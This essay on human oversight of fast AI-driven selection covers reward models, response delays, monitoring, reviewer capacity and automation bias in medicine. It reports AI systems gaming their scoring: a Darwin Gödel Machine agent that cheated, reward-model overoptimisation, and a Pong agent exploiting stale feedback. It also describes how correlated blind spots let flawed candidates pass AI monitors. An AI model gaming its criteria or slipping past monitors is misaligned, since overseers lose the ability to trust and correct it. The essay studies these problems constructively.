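People can also let software narrow the field, then choose from what remains themselves. Information theory can measure how much each contributes to the selection. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and choosing one of $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits. Picking one candidate out of 10,000 therefore takes about 13.3 bits. If software cuts the 10,000 to a shortlist of eight and a person picks one of those, the software supplies $\log_2(10{,}000/8) \approx 10.3$ bits and the person supplies 3.

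By this count, the person made 23% of the choice. With 100,000 candidates and the same shortlist, this share drops to 18%, a much slower fall than that of coverage. It falls faster if the process completes many generations between human choices. The sorting run kept two of six new programs every ten seconds. There are 15 possible pairs, so selection takes 3.9 bits per generation, or about 1,400 bits per hour. An engineer who chose from a shortlist of eight once an hour would supply about 0.2% of the total.

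Someone choosing from a shortlist of eight contributes at most three bits, and only if all eight options are equally likely to be chosen. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86% of people's choices went to the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. If someone chose the option the software favoured that often, and otherwise picked at random from the other seven, the choice would carry slightly less than one bit.

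Bits measure how far a choice narrows the options, regardless of whether the narrowing matters. A person who picks one of 10,000 candidates by lottery supplies all 13.3 bits without using any judgement. Most of the software's 10.3 bits may come from discarding programs that crash, which nobody would have kept. Halting a run is a choice between two options, so it supplies at most one bit, but it can matter more than every other decision in the run. When the software applies a criterion that a person wrote carefully, part of its contribution comes from that person.

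The count is more useful for showing what a shortlist excludes. If all eight programs on it descend from the tick-box program, the engineer's three bits only determine which data-losing program is chosen.

### Growth during a delay

The response delay is the time between a fault appearing and a human decision taking effect. If a faulty lineage doubles every $T$ minutes and the response delay is $D$ minutes, the lineage grows by a factor of $2^{D/T}$ before the decision takes effect. A lineage that doubles every ten minutes grows 64-fold in an hour. If the process runs ten times faster, the lineage doubles every minute, and it would run out of resources long before it grew by the factor of $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion, that the formula gives for an hour's delay. In a population of 10,000, the descendants of a single faulty candidate would replace nearly everything else within about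 a quarter of an hour.

The tenfold speed-up divided coverage by ten, but it raised the growth factor to the tenth power. To hold growth to 64-fold, people would have to respond in six minutes instead of an hour. Only faults that the criterion rewards grow this way. A fault that brings no advantage keeps roughly the same share of the population, so its harm grows only in proportion to the number of candidates produced during the delay.

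Pistillo and colleagues divide the response delay into the time until a monitor flags the behaviour, the time until a person looks at the flag, and the time until someone fixes the problem. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after the review began, so nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after a person was already looking, and a perfect monitor would have saved 15 minutes at most. This is one case, and nothing in it was doubling, but a fault that doubled every ten minutes would have doubled almost 17 times before the run ended.

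Delay also grows when reviewers have too much to do. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 transcripts a week, the last flag would wait almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues concede that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, though perhaps not fast enough for a severe one.

### Late corrections in control theory

Engineers have studied a related problem for decades. Control theory deals with keeping a system on course by measuring how far it has strayed and correcting it, and a correction that arrives late can make matters worse. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give a simple example:

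$$\dot y(t) = \rho\, y(t) + \kappa\, y(t-\tau)$$

Here $y$ is the deviation and $\dot y$ its rate of change. The deviation grows on its own at rate $\rho$, and the controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation a time $\tau$ earlier, with strength $\kappa$, which is negative. Without a delay, any push stronger than the growth brings the deviation to zero. Kunisch and Rodrigues prove that once the delay reaches $1/\rho$, no value of $\kappa$ can do this.

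Since the doubling time is $\ln 2/\rho$, this limit is about 1.44 doubling times. It is a little over 14 minutes for a deviation that doubles every ten minutes, and about 87 seconds for one that doubles every minute. A stronger correction shortens the limit. If the correction is twice as strong as the growth, the limit in the ten-minute case falls to less than nine minutes. This is because a strong correction based on an old measurement continues after the deviation has gone and drives the system off course in the other direction.

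In the remedy that Kunisch and Rodrigues develop, the controller predicts where the system will be when the correction arrives and corrects for that. This requires a good model of how the system changes and a good measurement of its current state. In the ten-minute case, if the count misses one faulty copy now, the prediction for an hour later will be 64 copies too low.

Another remedy is to change the system. In control theory, the maximum delay margin is, roughly, the longest delay with which some controller can still stabilise a system. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) notes that this margin is infinite for a system that is already stable, because it stays stable even if the controller does nothing. People who act slowly may therefore gain more from a process in which faults die out by themselves than from meeting sooner. Faults die out this way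 in Lo and Zhao's population as long as a well-adapted lineage survives.

The equation describes steering by repeated adjustment and has only one variable, so 1.44 is only a rough guide for selection processes. The equation does not cover halting a run or deleting a whole lineage. Those measures can work even after a long delay if people can still find every copy, but they don't undo the harm already done.

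### From judging everything to holding the stop button

Together, these limits move people through a series of roles as a process speeds up. Suppose each generation has 100 candidates and one winner, with the same ten reviewers.

| What people judge | How fast the process can run | What they can no longer catch |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | 120 candidates an hour | Faults they do not recognise |
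| Each generation's winner | 12 generations an hour if the run waits for approval, 120 if it does not | Good candidates that the evaluator discards |
| A sample | Faster, as long as people can respond before a fault takes over | Rare faults, and faults in winners outside the sample |
| Only the criterion, and whether to stop | Any speed | Any particular fault, unless its effects show up outside the scores |

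The limit is 12 generations an hour because a review takes five minutes and the next generation cannot start until it ends. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help, since the next winner doesn't exist until the current review is finished. If the run continues without waiting, ten reviewers working in parallel can cover 120 winners an hour. But each winner will have ten generations of descendants by the time its review is finished, and rejecting it means discarding them too.

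People who see only the winners cannot tell whether the evaluator is rejecting better candidates. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, they would have seen agent 114, which cheated, but not agent 96, which did not.

Sampling no longer helps people correct a fault if the fault can take over the population before they act on what the sample showed. If a single winner is the parent of the whole next generation, a fault in that winner takes over in one generation, and people can only go back to an earlier version. If the fault starts in one candidate in a population of 10,000 and people need an hour to respond, it takes over before they can act if the number of candidates carrying it doubles in less than about four and a half minutes.

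Once selection runs too fast for people to review each choice, they can control it only by setting the criterion in advance and by stopping the process. Scores based on the criterion cannot show that the criterion is wrong, so people need other evidence to decide when to stop, such as user complaints about lost data.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) sorts oversight by when it happens. People can watch a system as it runs, review its logs periodically, or set limits on what it may do before it starts and between cycles. As selection speeds up, people have to rely less on watching and more on logs and advance limits. This need not be a loss of control on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, but an organisation can also drift into reviewing after the fact without choosing to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when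 agents outpace their reviewers, and warns that this can begin unnoticed, long before anything fails.

### Whether AI can speed up the reviewers too

The same technology could also speed up reviewers. If an AI assistant cut the review time per candidate from five minutes to 30 seconds without reducing quality, the ten reviewers would again cover 1.2% of candidates after the tenfold speed-up.

In Naito's model, this reply depends on whether review capacity compounds at least as fast as the review load, in which case overload never comes. If the load grows at a compound rate $g$ per year and capacity stays fixed, doubling capacity postpones overload by $\ln 2/\ln(1+g)$ years, which is 2.6 years at 30% annual growth and one year if the load doubles every year. An assistant that makes reviewers faster by a fixed factor therefore only postpones overload. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones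 it by only 11.4 years at 30% growth, whereas halving the growth rate roughly doubles whatever time remains. Naito calls the basic constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and leaves out fields where a mechanical check can establish correctness, as Lean does for proofs.

People can't easily keep multiplying their capacity as machines can. After a second tenfold speed-up, the reviewers would have to judge each candidate in three seconds. By then the AI does the reviewing, and people read its summaries or trust its verdicts.

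The evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool can improve detection as well as speed. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found other incidents they may have missed.

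GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) followed 689 maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, as they began using it. At any given moment, human-submitted changes that the AI had reviewed were about 4% more likely to be accepted than changes it had not reviewed. This gain in speed was smaller for larger changes, and changes from automated accounts took longer than before. Maintainers also reviewed about 10% more changes, with 14% more comments on each. Faster review seems to have attracted more changes to review. Maintainers were not assigned the tool at random, so some may have adopted it because they expected more work, but the result gives little support to the idea that AI review alone will reduce human reviewers'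 workload.

AI reviewers can also share blind spots with the systems they check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that AI systems' failures are more correlated than those of human employees. Ten people will probably overlook different flaws, while a thousand copies of one AI reviewer may all overlook the same one. A selection process would then favor candidates with that flaw, because they could score highly without being caught.

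The best case for AI assistance may be that people can check the AI reviewer by sampling its verdicts. If they check 3,000 and find no errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 0.1%, whether it judges 10,000 candidates an hour or ten million. At ten million, a 0.1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong verdicts an hour. This bound on the error rate also applies only to candidates like those in the sample. Selection keeps changing the candidates, so people have to keep drawing new samples.

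## Human choices, made directly and through reward models

People can also do the scoring themselves. In the most direct form, a person looks at every candidate in a generation and picks the parents of the next one. Researchers have built such systems since the 1980s, mainly for pictures and sounds, because nobody could write down a formula for what people like. Users got tired after a few generations, so some researchers trained models to predict the users' ratings. AI developers now do the same on a much larger scale.

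### Breeding pictures by eye

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the best-known early program of this kind for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. It drew branching figures that he called biomorphs. Nine numbers, which served as genes, set the shape of each figure. The screen showed a parent and fourteen offspring, whose genes differed slightly from the parent's. The user clicked on one offspring, which moved to the centre and produced fourteen more. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins recalls breeding figures that looked like insects and flowers. The program did not score the figures, so the user supplied all of the selection, up to 3.8 bits per generation.

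Users could still choose only among the figures that the program drew. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found that random mutation produces some biomorphs many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that the common ones tend to be simple. In their simulations, a moderately good shape that arose often could prevail over a better one that arose rarely. Dawkins widened the range of figures when he added seven genes, including some for symmetry and repeated body segments, and began to get butterflies. Whoever builds the generator therefore influences the outcome, even when someone else makes every choice. This also applies when the generator is a language model that proposes programs.

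By the end of the century, engineers were using the method to fit hearing aids, compose melodies and draw faces. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers and named human fatigue as the biggest remaining problem. Each generation has to be small because a screen can fit only so many pictures and a listener can remember only so many sounds. Users also get tired, and will usually do at most 10 or 20 generations. One art program showed 20 images at a time, so a user who did 20 generations looked at 400 images. A process that makes 10,000 candidates an hour makes 400 in less than two and a half minutes.

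Takagi gave reasons to think that so few generations might be enough. Evolutionary search tends to improve fastest at the start. People also cannot tell very similar pictures or sounds apart, so the search only has to reach a region of good results. Coarser ratings help too, because deciding whether a picture deserves 62 or 63 points out of 100 is tiring. In tests, users were significantly less fatigued when they rated on a scale with only a few levels. In simulations, the lost precision began to matter only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time a human user would have stopped.

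In one experiment, people lit a computer-generated figure to create a particular mood, either by adjusting the lights themselves or by choosing among evolved versions. Choosing among evolved versions helped people with little or no experience but made no significant difference to experienced designers, who already knew what they wanted and how to get it.

### Sharing the work in Picbreeder

The website Picbreeder tried to get past the fatigue limit by dividing the generations among many people (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). A user saw 15 images, picked the ones they liked, and got 15 new images descended from those. When satisfied with an image, the user published it, and anyone else could then continue from there, which the site called branching. The original stayed available, so several people could take it in different directions.

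Individual users tired about as soon as Takagi's survey would suggest. A published image took an average of 20 generations in its final session, with a median of 11. But published images descended from chains of about ten sessions, often by different people, and averaged 151 generations in total. Only 2% of the 763 images in the site's top-rated category had taken 20 generations or fewer.

Branching also meant that Picbreeder's users did not have to agree on a direction. The earlier Living Image Project pooled its users' votes, so people who wanted different things could cancel each other out. It bred a new generation after every 300 votes and completed 25 generations in 14 months. Most of Picbreeder's top-rated images came from parents that were not top-rated themselves, so a process that kept only the popular images would have discarded many of the ancestors of later favourites.

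The work was still slow when many people shared it. Picbreeder's users completed over 140,000 generations in about three years. A computer would need 16 days at ten seconds per generation, the pace of the sorting run. Participation was also uneven. The site had more than 85,000 visits but only just over 500 registered users, and Secretan and colleagues call most visitors "merely spectators". The ten most prolific users published over half of the top-rated images. The site had about 7,500 images after three years, and Stanley, in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, counts almost 10,000 after seven, so new images seem to have been added much more slowly after the first three years.

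### Predicting the user's ratings

Some researchers in Takagi's survey tried to reduce the number of candidates a user had to see. In a typical design, the user rated a few candidates, and a function estimated the ratings of new candidates from how close their genes were to those of the rated ones. The system could then generate 200 candidates and show the user only the ten with the highest predicted ratings. Other designs predicted the ratings with a neural network.

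The results were disappointing. One display method predicted ratings well in simulation, but tests with people showed no significant reduction in fatigue. In another project, researchers trained a network to remove unmusical melodies before anyone heard them, and found the task very hard. Takagi offered two explanations. The distance measure treated all features alike, although eyebrows and mouths affect the impression of a face much more than hair does. Users also rated each candidate relative to the others in its generation, so a rating from several generations ago could be misleading even if the user's taste had not changed.

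In one robotics experiment in the survey, a person watched a robot learning to avoid obstacles and shone a light on its sensors whenever it did something undesirable. The system used these signals to build a model of what the person wanted. Evolution then continued with the model in the person's place.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward models work in much the same way, with a neural network as the predictor and far more candidates. To train one, a developer first has a model produce two answers to the same question and asks a person which is better, since people find this easier than giving a score. The developer repeats this for thousands of pairs. The next step is to turn the choices into scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score $s$ and assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$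 to answer $b$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. The reward model is a network that reads an answer and outputs its score, $s$. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. The network can then score answers that no person has seen. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the original model to produce answers that score highly.

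Adding ten points to every score changes none of the formula's probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot establish whether even the best answer is acceptable. A single score per answer also cannot represent circular preferences. If people consistently prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, and each pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three the same score, and therefore a 50% chance of being chosen in any pair.

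The formula also cannot distinguish divided opinion from a mild shared preference. If 60% of people always prefer $a$ and the other 40% always prefer $b$, the fitted scores differ by about 0.4, the same as if everyone chose $a$ 60% of the time. A system that optimises the score will produce $a$ for everybody. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons is therefore more like the Living Image Project than Picbreeder, where the 40% could have started their own branch.

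*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) showed that the method could work with people judging less than 1% of an agent's behaviour and a reward model scoring the rest. People watched pairs of short clips of the agent playing a video game or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the clip that looked better. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each, and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

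OpenAI later applied the method to language models. Unverifiable World's *The Human at the Console*, a book chapter on people as judges of software, recounts the best-known result. People preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human feedback, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. A reward model can learn from thousands of comparisons by many people, whereas the predictors in Takagi's survey had to learn one person's taste from a few dozen ratings in a single sitting. Developers can also reuse a reward model for as many candidates as they can generate.

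### When more optimisation makes answers worse

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Measuring the effect with real people would be expensive, because they would have to grade new answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against one of these, and used the gold model to score the results. They could then compare the score being optimised with the "true" score at every point.

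At first both scores rose. Then the true score levelled off and fell while the other continued to climb. The horizontal axis of this curve is the distance between the language model and its starting point. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that appeared earlier as growth regret, to measure how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gain in true score under reinforcement learning followed

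$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far. Beyond that distance, the answers are worse than before optimisation began. Larger reward models gave a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler method, closer to the selection processes described so far. The language model writes $n$ answers, and the process keeps the one with the highest score. The curve for this method is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which returns to zero at twice the distance of the peak, and the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Suppose true quality peaks when the process keeps the best of ten answers. According to these formulas, the gain is gone by the time it keeps the best of about 740. At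 10,000 candidates an hour, generating that many takes less than five minutes. The reward model's scores don't show where the peak is, so a developer needs fresh human judgements to find it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted it well. A model can easily learn from people's choices to favor longer answers instead of better ones, and smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so there were probably other errors to exploit.

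Both studies measured true quality with a model, the gold model in one and GPT-4 in the other, so they show that optimising against one model eventually lowers the score from another. The decline may come earlier or later with a human judge, whose choices are less regular than a network's.

Developers need to know how many human comparisons a given amount of optimisation requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that this is still largely unknown. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not derive a law for its effect, and later work has mostly taken the reward model as given. Such a law would let a developer who planned to search ten times harder work out how many more comparisons to collect first. For now, developers have to keep checking people's ratings and stop when the ratings begin to fall.

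### Judges that follow written principles

Developers can further reduce the need for human comparisons by having an AI model make them. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A language model reads two answers and one of the principles, then chooses the answer that fits the principle better. Developers train a reward model on these choices in the usual way. In the original version, the AI model compared answers for harmfulness, while people still compared them for helpfulness.

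With written principles, people set the criterion instead of judging candidates. Principles also have an advantage over thousands of comparisons because people can read, debate and change them. If a reward model trained on comparisons has learned to favour long answers, there is no written rule that people can delete to correct it.

An AI judge can also apply a principle to cases its writers did not foresee. In the sorting example, a judge that checked each program against the principle "the output must contain everything that was in the input" might have rejected the tick-box program in the second generation, even though the engineer had never thought of duplicates. This would work only if the judge could see the flaw in the code and the engineer had thought of the principle.

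A principle can be as incomplete as a test suite, though, and the AI judge may interpret it differently from the people who wrote it. The candidates also adapt to the judge. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured came from optimising hard against an imperfect scorer, and an AI judge is also an imperfect scorer. People therefore still have to check a sample of its verdicts, as they would with an AI reviewer.

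### Where to spend scarce judgements

Because each human judgement costs time, it makes sense to choose the questions carefully. Statisticians have worked on this since the 1950s, and in machine learning it goes by the name of active learning. If $\theta$ stands for what a person wants and $y_q$ for their answer to question $q$, the best next question is the one whose answer carries the most information about $\theta$:

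$$q^\star = \arg\max_q I(\theta; y_q)$$

A person's choice between two answers provides little information when the reward model can already predict it. If the model gives each answer an even chance of being preferred, the choice can provide one bit. If the model gives one answer a 99% chance, the choice provides at most 0.08 bits on average. A simple version of active learning therefore sends people the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. Another version trains several models and sends people the cases where their predictions disagree.

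Unpredictability alone is not enough, however. When people are indifferent or change their minds from day to day, their choices are unpredictable but reveal nothing about what they want. A model can also be confident about candidates it overrates, so people still have to judge some of those that the process is about to keep. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons on which several reward models disagreed, and found that on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. An Unverifiable World cites a similar warning from the computer scientist Burr Settles, that people often overestimate the gains from active learning.

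The form of the question also matters. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of question to teach a program to classify words as positive or negative. They timed people answering each kind, then used simulated annotators, based on real people's ratings, to count how many answers the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the total time for each kind.

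| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this word positive or negative? | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Which of these four words is the most positive (or most negative), and is it positive or negative? | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank these four words, and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs 85% fewer answers than simple labelling, but each answer takes about four times as long, so picking one word from four is slightly quicker overall than ranking. When the program chose its questions by expected information per second, it cut learning time by more than 57% compared with active learning from labels alone. This saving was measured with simulated annotators, which do not get tired or bored, so it may differ with real people.

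All these methods assume that people have stable preferences to discover. Ou's doctoral thesis, *The Intelligence in the Loop* (2023), tested this assumption in systems that repeatedly proposed a design and adjusted it to the user's feedback. The tasks were summarising text, improving the colours of a photograph and simplifying a three-dimensional model. Users often had inconsistent and unstable preferences, which led to worse results and left them dissatisfied. More expert users interacted for longer and were less satisfied, but their results were no better than novices'. This fits the psychologist Paul Slovic's view, summarised in *An Unverifiable World*, that people often construct a preference when asked for one.

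How much it matters that people change their minds depends on what the process is for. Many Picbreeder users had no particular image in mind and changed direction when something interesting appeared, which suited a site for exploring. In a reward model's training data, such changes appear as noise or contradictions. A developer can estimate the size of the problem by asking people some questions twice. If people reverse 20% of their own choices a week later, a reward model that agrees with them 80% of the time may be doing about as well as it can.

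Comparisons also go out of date because the candidates change. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball in play indefinitely. The early clips contained no such rallies, so people had no chance to reject them. People who judge candidates from the current generation can object to new behaviour like this.

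### Steering a population of programs

In all these methods, people contribute ratings or choices, and the system determines how they are used. Experts often know things that a rating can't express, such as why a program is slow or which two ideas would work well together. Takagi's survey already included systems that let users intervene directly, for example by keeping the eyebrows of a face unchanged while the rest continued to evolve. EvoMaestro extends direct intervention to programs written by a language model.

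Liang, He and colleagues (2026) began *EvoMaestro* by interviewing eight engineers and graduate students while they explored a finished run of 50 programs in the interface of ShinkaEvolve, an existing system for evolving code. The participants most wanted to know the idea behind each program and which ideas were promising, but they had only scores, code changes and logs. One said, "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand".

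EvoMaestro's main view is a circular family tree of programs, with the oldest in the middle and colour showing the score. A language model summarises which strategies have worked or failed, explains any program on request, and comments on individual lines of code. The system highlights programs that score at least 15% better than their parents. Experts can compare how similar programs are in their ideas as well as their code.

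They can then act in four ways:

- Suggest picks a program as a parent and gives the language model written advice for changing it.
- Merge combines two programs, with optional instructions.
- Ban prevents a program from becoming a parent again.
- The pacing control lets the run continue freely, pause after each generation, or advance one program at a time.

One of the researchers, an expert in algorithm design, used the system for about 16 hours over seven days on a problem of routing traffic in a computing cluster, without writing any code himself. After 92 programs, he noticed that the best ones finished within 20 seconds although the rules allowed 50. He suggested that the top program keep searching until just before the limit, and its score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging it with a program that used a different method raised the score to 45,000. By the end, the run had produced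 over 200 programs, and the best scored 45,800.

Twelve people then compared EvoMaestro with the ShinkaEvolve interface, using each for 25 minutes on a different task. They rated EvoMaestro higher on all eight questions that applied to both. Its average rating for understanding the run was 6.2 out of 7, against 4.7 for ShinkaEvolve, and participants reported significantly less mental workload and frustration with it. Some of the frustration with ShinkaEvolve may have come from having to write down what they would have done, since its interface gave them no way to intervene. Liang and colleagues did not test whether people made better choices with EvoMaestro or whether the programs improved.

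Of the four tests of meaningful participation, EvoMaestro helps most with information. People can see what a program is meant to do, and the highlighting would have drawn attention to the tick-box program, which was more than five times as fast as its rivals. But the ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and Liang and colleagues warn that the generated explanations can be plausible and wrong. If an explanation had described the tick-box program as an efficient sort, the fault would have been harder to notice.

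EvoMaestro gives the expert enough time to judge programs by letting him slow the process down. In the demonstration, he spent just under five minutes per program on average, about the same as the reviewers in the earlier example of coverage. He did not study every program, and sometimes let the system make 20 more while he did other work. Filters helped people navigate 50 to 200 programs, but nobody has shown that they would help with thousands.

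The interface lets its user redirect a run, but whether they have permission to do so, and know that the responsibility is theirs, depends on their organisation. This was simple in the demonstration because the expert was working on a problem he had chosen.

The last test is whether a different choice would have changed the result. Each suggestion and merge produced a program that would not otherwise have existed, and the scores rose after some of them. But there was no parallel run without the expert, so his interventions may have saved a week of searching or only an hour. Also, none of the four controls changes the scoring function. Study participants were asked to look for weaknesses in that function, and someone who found one could ban the programs that exploited it. To stop new ones from winning, they would have to pause the run and rewrite the function.

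## What happens to people who review fast systems

EvoMaestro let its expert redirect the search. Most people who work with fast systems have a narrower role. They accept or reject what the software proposes, such as a code change, a diagnosis or the winner of a generation. Although nothing passes this approval gate without someone's consent, it is a weaker control than it looks because people accept many faulty proposals. Their attention fades, they defer to the software, and they gradually lose the skills needed to disagree with it. They also fall behind, and they often have only the software's own description to judge by.

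### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified most of these problems in process plants and aircraft cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers who see human operators as unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, mainly watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

Experiments dating back to 1950 have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

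Taking over from an automated system is difficult without practice. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while someone out of practice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which is impossible in an emergency. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

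Bainbridge's argument about speed applies most directly to selection processes. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person has no clear basis for that judgement. She called this "an impossible task". If people have to follow the details, she wrote, the computer must use methods they understand and work at a rate they can follow, even when that is inefficient. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

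### Deferring to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Aviation researchers described it first, but the clearest measurements now come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

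| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to what they believe is AI advice. The effect of a working product may differ.

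Training people to use AI does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had received such training and were free to ignore a language model's recommendations. Physicians who saw error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those who saw some flawed ones scored 73.3%.

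### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

A reviewer's main value is noticing when a system that used to work stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, which the instructions described as 96% accurate in validation. The researchers set the AI's advice by hand so that it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the visual display also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further clue that something was wrong.

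The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help. But in the last block, this group scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the advice first. The pattern across all four blocks was statistically significant, but with 24 people per group, the gap in the last block alone could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

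The group's first answers did not become less accurate over the four blocks, but the physicians became less confident in them, and this happened before their trust in the AI fell. In the last block, the advice was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every physician who first disagreed with the AI and then switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

The first block raises a different problem, since the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians who used it only 81%. Suppose an AI is right with probability $r$, and a reviewer overturns a fraction $c$ of its wrong answers and a fraction $w$ of its right ones. When there are two possible answers, their combined accuracy is

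$$A = r(1-w) + (1-r)c$$

Review improves on the AI's accuracy $r$ only if $c/w$, the reviewer's chance of overturning a wrong answer divided by the chance of overturning a right one, exceeds $r/(1-r)$. The ratio has to exceed 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. The physicians overturned 58% of the wrong answers in the last block. If they overturned the same share in the first block, they must have overturned about 16% of the right answers there, which is a ratio of less than four. At that ratio, their review would improve on the AI only if the AI was right less than about 78% of the time. Reviewers in a selection process may have an easier task, because rejecting a good candidate does little harm when another is almost as good.

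The study used a laboratory task with a single type of decision and no patient to examine. The AI's decline was unusually fast and complete, and it always came in the same order, so Schlicker and colleagues cannot rule out order effects. They also cannot separate the effect of the bad advice in the last block from that of the mismatched display. But participants had no competing duties and could replay each sound as often as they liked, and the researchers expect fatigue and time pressure to make oversight harder in a clinic.

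Earlier evidence on judging first was more favourable. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI, although people liked it less than a simpler interface. Judging first may help when people have reason to trust their own answer. The physicians may have had less reason to, because they had just read that their assistant was 96% accurate.

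### Skills that fade and queues that grow

Colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous, has provided evidence for Bainbridge's claim about lost skill. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a study of 1,443 procedures done without AI. Doctors' detection rate in these procedures was about six percentage points lower after AI became part of their routine. The study was observational, and the number of procedures had also risen, so fatigue may explain part of the drop. ThePrint reports a similar result for beginners from a 2026 Anthropic study, in which people who delegated software tasks entirely to AI worked faster but did not learn the skill, so they may never become able to review the work.

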